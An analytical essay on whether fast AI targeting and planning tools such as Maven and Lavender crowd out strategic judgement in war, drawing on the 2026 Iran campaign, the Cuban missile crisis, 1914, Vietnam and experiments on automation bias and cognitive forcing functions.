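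The Pentagon could clear up much of this but had not published its findings by 26 November. In March, Central Command declined to comment on the strike or AI's role in it, citing the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and one asked again in October.

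Even a complete investigation may be unable to establish what the AI did. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was impossible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. A military that doesn't record which software contributed to a strike can't learn whether the software makes mistakes more or less likely.

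### Congress and the question of control

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists accountability, civilian protection and human control over life-and-death decisions among the commission's concerns. The witnesses came from universities, research institutes and rights groups, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. According to Oliverio, they warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI.

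In a June statement, Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued that a military that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets can't use lack of time as an excuse for failing to take legally required precautions. This principle is sound for individual strikes, but it doesn't cover whether the war is worth fighting. The hearing notice doesn't mention war aims or when to stop fighting either.

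Congress can ask about those too, but its members also have limited attention. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* that he couldn't say whether a person always approved strikes, because he didn't know in enough detail how the Pentagon used AI. "My plate is full already," he said, adding that he wasn't looking for such detail. There is no sign that fast targeting caused his heavy workload, so his answer shows only that oversight competes with other work.

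### Israel's systems in Gaza

Israel had used AI to produce targets for years before the Iran war. Its Gospel system mainly suggests buildings to attack, and its Lavender system suggests people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war.

People inside the military have described very short reviews, and one officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target Lavender suggested. According to Just Security, reporting indicates that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations like human decisions. The Israeli military disputes this. It told *The Guardian* in April 2024 that it does not use AI to identify people as terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

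Both accounts could be partly true, because a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show how long people spent on each one. Without records of the reviews, outsiders can't tell how common short reviews were. Even if short reviews were routine, they would be evidence of errors made in haste and automation bias, not of leaders failing to consider the war's purpose.

In May 2024 Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, complained publicly that he had repeatedly asked the cabinet who would govern Gaza after the war and had received no response. A senior minister had therefore found time to think about how the war should end, and the obstacle was getting an answer from the prime minister. Constant strikes may have made it easier for the government to put off answering, but disagreement within the coalition would also explain the delay.

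### Did fast targeting displace thinking about the war?

The war with Iran went badly enough to raise the suspicion that faster targeting had made higher-level judgement worse. In June, Turse argued in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (2026) that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. By August the White House was divided over strategy, according to International Business Times' *'The Forever War'* (2026). In late November, O'Connor wrote that Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz.

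Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official who testified at the September hearing, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He says that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether more strikes bring strategic success. He thinks an excessive focus on the number of targets struck damaged America's ability to win. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* similarly argues that deliberation shrinks when people start to associate success with the speed and scale of targeting.

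Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, rejects the idea that the campaign failed. Brennan quotes him as saying that the United States met its military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. But almost any bombing campaign degrades something, so by this standard it is hard to tell success from hitting a lot of targets. The attacks on tankers in November also suggest that Iran could still threaten the region.

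Leaders could have deliberated carefully and still had a bad outcome. They may have been wrong about how Iran would respond, or wanted something that bombing couldn't achieve. Ariane Tabatabai and Julia Curlee offer a different explanation in *Bir otopsi*, a Turkish version of their analysis. They trace the failure directly to Trump's campaign against the "deep state", his name for career officials he considers disloyal. If the people most likely to object had already left or been silenced, dissent would have been weak however long it took to choose targets.

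Feldstein's explanation also needs evidence about how leaders spent their time. That evidence would show whether anyone senior asked in February what would happen after Khamenei's death, and whether target reviews or strike counts took up the meeting where they might have discussed it. Reporters have so far described how the military chose targets in much more detail than how the White House chose its aims. But the division in August shows that people inside the government were arguing about strategy by then, five months after the bombing began.

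British targeting procedure allows for some of this thinking. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser asks "should we?" For example, intelligence may locate an enemy commander in a crowded district. Killing him might be lawful but could still anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement, or divide the allies.

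Software can help a lawyer apply established rules to a strike, but Summers points out that there is no fixed rule for answering the policy adviser's question. An adviser who had to answer it for 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without a break, would have about 86 seconds for each. Reviewing the list in advance would allow more time, but some answers change once the war starts. The adviser also considers one strike at a time, so they might give 1,000 sensible answers and still not notice that the whole campaign was a mistake.

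### When targets stand in for strategy

A plentiful supply of targets could replace strategy without anyone intending it. When a bombing campaign isn't working, its leaders can escalate, negotiate, change their aims or stop, and each of these is painful. They can also carry on as long as there are targets left on the list, and every strike gives them a number to report that looks like progress. If software makes it easy to refill the list, they can postpone the painful choice for longer.

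Whether AI has this effect depends on how quickly it finds targets compared with how quickly the military strikes them. Suppose a list starts with 9,000 targets and the military strikes 300 a day. The list runs out in 30 days if nobody adds to it, in 90 days if software adds 200 targets a day, and never if software adds 300 a day. But if faster planning also lets the military strike 600 a day while software adds 200, the list runs out in about 23 days, which could force leaders to reconsider sooner.

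By July, Cooper had told the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources cited by the news site Axios. Reports that the White House was divided followed within weeks. This sequence is consistent with plentiful targets having delayed the argument about strategy. But the war's cost and the approaching midterm elections could also have started the argument, and two events in one war are weak evidence.

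Earlier wars without AI are a better test of whether running out of targets forces leaders to find a strategy. O'Connor compares Cooper's problem with what the Air Force general Curtis LeMay said about Korea and what Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, said about Afghanistan. In both wars the Americans ran short of good targets long before the fighting ended. The war in Afghanistan still lasted twenty years, which suggests that running out of targets does not reliably force leaders to find a strategy.

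In Vietnam, American commanders couldn't measure progress by the ground they held, so they counted enemy dead. For his book *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had commanded there. Only 2 per cent thought the body count was a valid measure of progress. Almost 70 per cent said they had been uncertain of the war's objectives.

Most of these generals knew that the count was a poor measure, and the war lasted long enough for them to think about a better one, so a shortage of time can't have been the main problem. Their superiors wanted numbers, and an officer who reported a high count did better than one who asked what it meant. Officers could be rewarded in the same way for targets struck per day, and software that makes that number easy to increase would strengthen the temptation to chase it.

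The Gulf War of 1991 is a counterexample. The American-led coalition bombed Iraq for 38 days, the same length as the first phase of the Iran campaign, then invaded and stopped fighting within days. It had plenty of targets, but its aim was limited to removing Iraqi forces from Kuwait, so its leaders could tell when they had finished. Plentiful targets may do the most harm when the aim is vague, because the target count then gives people something definite to pursue.

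The older wars make it more plausible that leaders mistake destruction for progress, but less plausible that AI is the main reason. If leaders made this mistake in Vietnam without AI, the fact that it happened again in Iran doesn't show that Maven caused it. Showing that would require evidence that leaders with fast targeting took longer to question their aims than similar leaders without it, and these wars differ too much for that comparison.

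### The case for speed

Faster information can save the lives of a military's own people. According to Brennan, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, says AI cut the time for sending intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew can now turn away from an air-defence missile battery it would otherwise have flown over. Conley credits AI with making crews safer, but this is his judgement rather than a measured reduction in losses.

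Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, also favours using AI to help select targets, because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in 1991, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports the process of choosing and striking targets or controls it. This distinction helps with assigning responsibility but is less useful for detecting crowding out, which can happen even when AI only supports people's decisions.

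Slower targeting without AI has killed civilians too. In 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that it had used a faulty method to locate the building, that its databases gave the embassy's old address, and that reviews caught neither mistake. One intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. The case closely resembles Minab.

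Rushed decisions could be just as deadly without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor says investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Software that clearly showed the crew the flight's identity and course might have prevented the attack.

Slow targeting also makes mistakes, so a fair comparison has to count the errors of both processes. AI could reduce the error rate per strike and still cause more mistakes in total, if it increased the number of strikes by a larger factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow process strikes 100 targets a day and wrongly hits civilians in 2 per cent of cases, or twice a day. A fast process with half the error rate and ten times as many strikes would wrongly hit civilians ten times a day. It would kill more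 civilians despite being more accurate, unless the extra strikes ended the war much sooner.

Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI that copies existing military tasks could make these errors faster, and he worries most that nobody will check the results afterwards. He adds that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them. One obvious request would be a tool that compares each target's file with recent satellite pictures. It could check every site on the list while planners were still deciding whether to go to war.

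The Pentagon has so far put more effort into adopting AI than into evaluating it. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its leading AI projects. In May, it went from one to eight companies cleared to supply advanced AI to its most secret networks, but it did not expand its staff or facilities for testing their models to match.

Some benefits of speed don't depend on producing more targets. A warning that reaches a pilot in three seconds doesn't add to the list of strikes awaiting approval or give anyone a reason to continue a campaign that isn't working. A military could speed up warnings, medical evacuation and checks on old intelligence as much as possible while limiting how many new targets its staff nominate in a day.

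## Do leaders and officers judge worse when time is short or AI is fast?

President John F. Kennedy believed that he would have chosen less wisely in the Cuban missile crisis if he had been forced to act within a day, and recordings of his meetings support this. But extra time doesn't guarantee good judgement. The governments of Europe had more than a month in the summer of 1914 and still went to war. Recent studies of officers who work with AI have mostly measured whether the officers trust its advice and whether its plans would work, but haven't measured whether fast AI makes people think less about strategy.

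### Cuba, October 1962

On 14 October 1962, an American spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy learned of them on the morning of 16 October and met his advisers three hours later. He recorded the meetings. Welch and Blight point out in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that nobody else knew about the recording, except possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general. The tapes are therefore better evidence of what people thought at the time than memoirs are.

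In the first meeting, which the JFK Library has transcribed, Secretary of State Dean Rusk described two broad options. The United States could bomb the missiles without warning, or it could first put pressure on Cuba and the Soviet Union and consult its allies. Most of the discussion was about bombing. President Kennedy asked whether to hit only the missiles or also the airfields and air defences, and Robert Kennedy added invasion to the list. A naval blockade came up mainly as a way to keep out new missiles once the bombing had started. Near the end the president said, "We're certainly going to do number one," meaning bombing the missiles.

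General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, understood Kennedy the same way. Taylor's notes, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the record, October 16*, record that Kennedy was certain they should at least destroy all the known missiles.

Some of those present had doubts. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked whether President Kennedy had definitely ruled out a political approach. Robert Kennedy warned that wider bombing would kill a lot of people and that the Soviets could send more missiles in response. After lunch, Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, urged the president not to bomb before exploring a peaceful solution.

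The group met again that evening. According to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara now proposed a blockade as a middle course. The navy would stop further offensive weapons from reaching Cuba, aircraft would watch the island openly, and the United States would threaten to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba made any offensive move. McNamara admitted the plan had major defects.

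Bundy then asked how much the missiles changed the balance of power. The Joint Chiefs thought they changed it substantially, but McNamara answered, "Not at all." Kennedy remarked that the Soviets could already blow up the United States, and called the crisis a political struggle as much as a military one. He had said publicly that he wouldn't allow such missiles in Cuba, and he thought doing nothing after that would be dangerous.

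This was an attempt to reframe the problem. If the missiles gave the Soviets a decisive military advantage, the United States had to destroy them quickly. If the main danger was that Kennedy would seem to break his word, he could show in other ways that he meant it. The new framing came up about seven hours after the first meeting began, but Kennedy still ended that part of the discussion by asking for preparations to bomb. His advisers already had the alternative, but they needed five days to work out whether it was better than the plan they had started with.

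By 21 October Kennedy had chosen the blockade, which he called a quarantine. University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* gives some of the reasons. The CIA wasn't sure it had found all the missile sites, and it hadn't. A surprise attack would also have resembled Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. In *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the crisis, Robert Kennedy (1969) recalls passing a note that compared their position to that of the Japanese leader Tojo. One participant later wrote in *Time* that the risk of missing some missiles was the deciding factor for the president.

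People who wanted to attack also dissented strongly. On 20 October, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), Taylor reported that the Joint Chiefs favoured an air strike the following Tuesday. He argued that attacking was less risky than letting the missiles stay. Kennedy acknowledged that the blockade had a serious weakness, because about fifty missiles would be ready by mid-December if the United States did nothing else. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force and Admiral George Anderson of the Navy kept pressing for military action.

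In December Kennedy said in the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962) that about 15 people had discussed the crisis for five or six days and had often changed their minds. If they had had to act in the first 24 hours, he said, they probably wouldn't have chosen "as prudently as we finally did". Several members of Congress had suggested a different course when he briefed them just before announcing the blockade. He thought they would probably have agreed with him if they had spent five days considering the alternatives.

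The transcripts strongly suggest that Kennedy and his advisers would have chosen to bomb if they had decided on the first day. Whether that would have been worse depends on the Soviet response, which nobody can know. On 27 October, when the Joint Chiefs recommended an air attack followed by an invasion, the CIA believed that no nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. Thirty years later, the Americans learned that 162 had already been there, according to Time. Five days of deliberation had led the advisers to a safer option but hadn't uncovered the warheads, which were one of the best arguments for it.

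They also got new information during those days, including what further photographs showed and how many missiles an attack might miss. So we can't tell how much of the change came from this information and how much from thinking longer. A commander with fast software might get the same information in an afternoon.

Fast intelligence work helped give Kennedy time to think. George explains in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* that Kennedy could deliberate at length because the Americans found the missiles before they could be fired. This supports the optimists, who expect faster lower-level work to leave more time for higher-level judgement.

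Slow preparation for the attack may have helped too. McNamara said the Air Force could strike almost within hours if it had to. But under the plan he described on the first evening, the earliest date for a strike was Saturday 20 October, because staff had to study new photographs and prepare instructions for each mission. Taylor expected to brief about 400 pilots. Software like Maven might have had everything ready by Wednesday. Kennedy could still have waited, since faster planning would not have brought the missiles any closer to completion. But he had already said he would bomb them, and he would have had one less reason to keep talking. This is speculation, but it shows how a delay with no strategic purpose can still be useful.

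The blockade gave Kennedy more time as well. In a later meeting, he said that it wouldn't remove the weapons by itself, so the United States would have to trade something for them or attack (Miller Center, 2023). In the interview, he said the blockade's advantage was that it left him free to take stronger steps if it failed. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev eventually withdrew the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

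Kennedy didn't think slower decisions were always better. In the same interview he recalled that his advisers had been unanimous but wrong before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The government had spent months planning that invasion. He also said a president had to hurry officials along because "otherwise you can wait while the world collapses," and complained that the State Department had taken many weeks to answer a Soviet note.

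### July 1914

The crisis that led to the First World War lasted much longer. A Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary didn't send its ultimatum to Serbia until 23 July, which gave its ministers time to deliberate and hear dissent. The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, opposed an immediate war on 7 July but gave way a week later.

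The ministers deliberately left other governments less time. They waited to deliver the ultimatum until the French president was leaving Russia, so that the two allies would find it harder to coordinate their response. Serbia then had 48 hours to reply. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were all fighting. Although the crisis lasted five weeks, the major powers outside Vienna and Berlin had only about 12 days after the ultimatum. Like the slow computer companies that rushed their final choice, European governments took a long time overall but decided some of the most important questions in a hurry.

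Fast lower-level work contributed to the hurry. Military staffs had prepared detailed railway timetables for moving millions of soldiers to the borders, and each feared that an enemy who started first would gain a dangerous lead. Germany's plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so when Russia mobilised, German leaders felt they had little time to negotiate. On 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly hoped to keep France out of the war and asked to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, replied that nobody could improvise such a change.

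Some leaders in Vienna and Berlin wanted a war with Serbia and knowingly risked a larger one, so the timetables alone don't explain the war that followed. Historians still disagree about how much each cause mattered. More time wouldn't have helped much if those leaders had used it to pursue the same aim.

These two cases can disprove simple rules. 1914 shows that weeks of diplomacy don't always prevent a disaster, and Cuba shows that a government can move away from its first choice within days, apparently for the better. Two cases can't show how often either happens, especially since people study them for their dramatic outcomes. Neither government faced the same crisis twice, once with fast staff work and once with slow.

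### Games with fast machines

Researchers can use war games to run a crisis more than once, although most don't. In the 2020 RAND game that Daniels cited, machine speed led to quicker escalation. The game is a useful warning about automated weapons, but it mostly concerns decisions that machines make too fast for people to stop. A leader might have plenty of time to think about strategy until such a weapon fires. An essay in War on the Rocks also argues that faster and shorter decisions create new ways for an unintended nuclear war to start.

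Later games have used language models, but some, such as Drinkall's simulated crises, had no human players. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that are more useful here because officers played using an AI assistant. The assistant, Donovan, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

On 18 July, a team playing a game about the Pacific asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed it. The plan looked sensible but called for resources the team didn't have. The players noticed this after about thirty minutes, yet one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the plan had anchored the players' thinking, which delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

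The half-hour delay is evidence that a quick first answer can make people slower to change their minds. But teams also get attached to bad plans that people write, as Kennedy's advisers did at first with bombing. Without a second team that started from a human plan, we can't tell whether the AI made this worse.

On 1 July, officers training as strategists had to recommend an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither their proposals nor the AI's mentioned Taiwan, which the instructor considered a serious omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can't reason about unprecedented situations because they only find patterns in existing data.

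That conclusion goes too far. Taiwan is not an unprecedented issue, since people have written a great deal about it and China. The model probably left it out because neither the scenario nor the officers had mentioned it, and someone who had asked what else China might want could have received a useful answer. The officers also left Taiwan out, so the exercise doesn't show that they would have done better alone. It does show that an AI may fail to broaden a group's narrow description of the problem. The officers' final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they didn't simply adopt its view.

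Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, and newer ones may notice more omissions.

### Whether officers trust AI

Experiments suggest that many officers are too sceptical of AI to approve whatever it suggests. If they did, fast AI would lead to fast decisions with little human thought.

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that tested how a detailed replica of a real AI targeting system affected decisions about strikes. Its abstract, quoted in full by Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Algorithm aversion means rejecting or discounting a machine's recommendation even when it is better than one's own judgement. When the system gave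 reasons for its recommendations, people were less averse and considered them more thoughtfully.

This result seems to contradict reports that Israeli operators spent only seconds on each target suggested by Lavender. One reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether participants behaved differently because researchers were watching. They may also have had fewer decisions to make, and someone who carefully weighs a few strikes in an experiment might be less careful by the hundredth strike of a long shift. Still, the result counts against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine.

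Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. For each of ten pictures of aircraft, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most trials, they then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

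On the easier pictures, where people could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that about 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of the public followed the AI when it was wrong.

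The paper also reports that cadets rejected the AI's correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the totals match the number of all easier trials with AI advice. The figures therefore probably include many people who kept a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed, which isn't aversion.

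The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but their training may not be the reason. They took the test in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds, although the statistical model adjusted for this. They were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

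Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues say that when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew didn't believe the system. If so, better software alone might not have saved the passengers.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of more senior officers, who were students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Lushenko gave them nine descriptions of an AI technology in a large war. The descriptions varied randomly in nine features, such as the AI's purpose, its precision and how many civilians died. The officers rated how much they trusted the technology, and Lushenko converted their ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

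Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the AI shared control, and 0.59 when the AI acted alone. The number of civilian deaths affected trust most, and trust fell to 0.47 when deaths were highest. Whether China or Russia also used the technology made no clear difference. This suggests that officers don't automatically trust AI more when a rival adopts it, although a rival's use of AI might still make them hurry.

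Lushenko presents these results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but most of the descriptions were of battlefield technology, such as drones for strikes or intelligence. Trusting a drone to find a tank is different from trusting an AI's advice on whether to start a war. He suggests that researchers who doubt the results carry over to strategic decisions could ask directly about deterrence or ending a war. He also admits that his survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

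### Planning with AI

AI can produce good plans very quickly. In September 2025, the US Air Force's DASH-3 experiment in Las Vegas compared AI tools from six companies with military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. They had an hour to solve problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce options, 48 per cent of which were workable. The AI tools were up to 90 per cent faster, which would mean about 2 minutes, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were workable.

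The comparison favoured the AI in several ways. The 97 per cent comes from the best tool, while the 48 per cent covers all the options people produced. Many of the people had trained mainly for air operations, so the problems were unfamiliar, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had carefully reformatted this material for its software beforehand.

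Even so, a tool that reliably gives the range of every missile would be useful to a tired staff. If it saved 17 minutes in an hour, the commander could use them to ask whether the mission made sense, though the experiment didn't test whether commanders would do this. Producing options was also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model.

In an article for the Modern War Institute, three captains in the 101st Airborne Division say their brigade did use the time well. During a training exercise at Fort Polk in Louisiana, a planning officer explained a defensive operation aloud at a map for twenty minutes while software transcribed it. Thirty minutes later, an AI had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's required format. The staff produced three full orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains say is faster than most brigades manage.

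The officers kept the AI out of the decisions that mattered most. They worked out the possible courses of action by hand, and the commander chose among them. But the AI did help challenge the plan by generating awkward questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. This is a practical way to encourage dissent with fast software, since nobody has to be the person who objects.

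The captains believe this gave the commander more time to understand the problem and decide which risks to accept. They were in a good position to judge, but they were assessing their own work and had no similar brigade without AI for comparison. They don't report how long the commander spent on these questions or whether the plans improved. Checking the drafts also took effort, because the AI invented names and got some travel times wrong by up to an hour.

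### Plans that avoid a choice

A well-written plan can make it seem that someone has already made the difficult decisions. Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at the headquarters of US forces in Japan, warns about this in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026). He used Claude through Maven, along with other models, to help plan a campaign, and found that they easily produced orderly, balanced plans. But a campaign usually requires a commander to decide which aims matter most, and a balanced plan can hide that nobody has made that decision.

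In a made-up example, a headquarters has 90 aircraft and three aims: protecting its bases, escorting supply ships and destroying enemy launchers. Each aim needs 45 aircraft to succeed. An AI might assign 30 to each and write a detailed schedule that looks complete, but all three aims would fail. A commander who gave up one aim could achieve the other two. More analysis could reveal the shortage, but someone would still have to decide which aim to abandon.

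Planners wrote vague, balanced plans long before AI. Denzel thinks AI makes the problem worse because such plans used to take a lot of work, which forced people to spend time on the difficult parts. He says he has seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision. He also warns that the speed of algorithms "threatens to crowd out the time required for judgment".

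But in his best example, AI helped with reframing. The headquarters in Japan had to prepare for war, manage an alliance and carry out American policy. Its planners used the models to quickly produce several descriptions of its purpose. Each description explained some of the headquarters' work but distorted the rest. After seeing them all fail, the planners advised the commander to stop looking for a single purpose and accept three separate roles. A staff that needed a week to develop each description might have settled for the first one.

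Denzel therefore recommends using AI to generate several descriptions of a problem, then slowing down to study where each one fails. He was one of the planners, so this is a practitioner's account rather than a test. It suggests that fast AI can help or harm reframing, depending partly on whether people ask it for one polished plan or several competing ones.

### What the studies measured

The studies of AI and military staffs differ in what they compared and what they assessed:

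| Source | What it compared | What it assessed |
|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | AI and human advice, with different stakes and explanations | Decisions about strikes |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and the public, with right and wrong advice | Changed answers and accuracy |
| Lushenko | Technologies with different features | Trust |
| Breaking Defense | AI tools and people | Speed and whether plans would work |
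| Wilcox and Metcalf | Nothing systematically | Observers' impressions of two exercises |
| Modern War Institute | Nothing systematically | Hours per order and the staff's own impressions |
| Denzel | Nothing systematically | A planner's own experience |

None of them scored reframing, dissent or the quality of strategy. Reframing failed in the missing discussion of Taiwan and succeeded with the three roles in Japan, but nobody counted how often either happens with and without AI. The officer who said the machine had approved the plan may have discouraged an objection, but the observers didn't record how many objections people raised or whether anyone listened to them.

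High scores for trust and accuracy wouldn't show that someone's higher-level judgement is sound. A cadet can identify every aircraft correctly without knowing why the two countries are fighting. The Air Force's evaluators asked whether an option would work, and a well-prepared plan to bomb the Cuban missile sites on 20 October 1962 might have passed that test.

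## How should an AI adviser take this effect into account?

An AI adviser should keep answering routine requests quickly. It should interrupt only when a step is hard to undo, or when many small decisions have started to change the larger one, and it should let the people it advises choose the pace. Experiments partly support this approach. Software that raises objections or makes people think first can help them catch mistakes and share what they know, but several such designs have failed. None of the experiments tested whether people reconsidered the purpose of a war or a company.

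### Thinking before accepting an answer

Designers can make it harder to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking, for example by having people commit to their own answer first. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. They received suggestions from a simulated AI that recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw it immediately with an explanation, or had no AI.

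When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people with one of the interruptions and 49 per cent for people without AI. The interruptions recovered less than half the lost accuracy. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, they made no significant difference, which suggests that people also rejected some good advice. The three kinds of interruption didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first is better than waiting.

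Participants found the interruptions more complex than getting the suggestion straight away. The more they liked and trusted their version of the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. So high user ratings are weak evidence that an adviser protects people's judgement.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three interruptions did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did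 neither.

People who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changes. But they didn't do significantly better than the group with no questions, and their feedback was less accurate than that group's in an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions, but these results only weakly support this.

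### Diagnostic time-outs

Doctors sometimes pause to reconsider a diagnosis. *Learners' perceptions of the medical pause* points out that someone has to decide when to pause, and that beginners may not be able to judge this. In *Effects of reflection-through-action on collaborative clinical reasoning skills*, teams of second-year dental students practised treating simulated emergencies, some with a structured pause for reflection. Experts rated both groups' performance about equally. An analysis of how the teams worked found that those with the pause coordinated better, but better coordination is only indirect evidence that patients would benefit.

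Teaching doctors to watch for their own biases may not help either. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors, cites a 2014 controlled trial whose title reports the "ineffectiveness" of forcing strategies in diagnosis. Suggesting ideas that doctors have missed looks more promising. In *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, an older study, doctors recorded their own diagnoses of sick children and then consulted software that suggested others. They typically spent 1 minute and 38 seconds on the advice. Their average diagnostic score rose by 6.9 points, but their treatment plans improved by only 1.5 points.

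A time-out may work better if an event triggers it. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* proposes one whenever a treatment fails to have the expected effect. If asthma drugs don't help, for example, the doctor should ask whether the patient has asthma before adding another drug. A military adviser could use the same rule. If the staff expected missile attacks to stop once half the launchers were gone, but the attacks continue, the software should flag the failed prediction before listing more launchers.

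### Devil's advocates, human and artificial

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the group. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues reported in 2001 that sincere dissenters led groups to think of more and better solutions than devil's advocates did. One likely reason is that a group can dismiss an assigned objection as a performance. The devil's advocate also may not know the best objection, and someone else who does may be keeping quiet.

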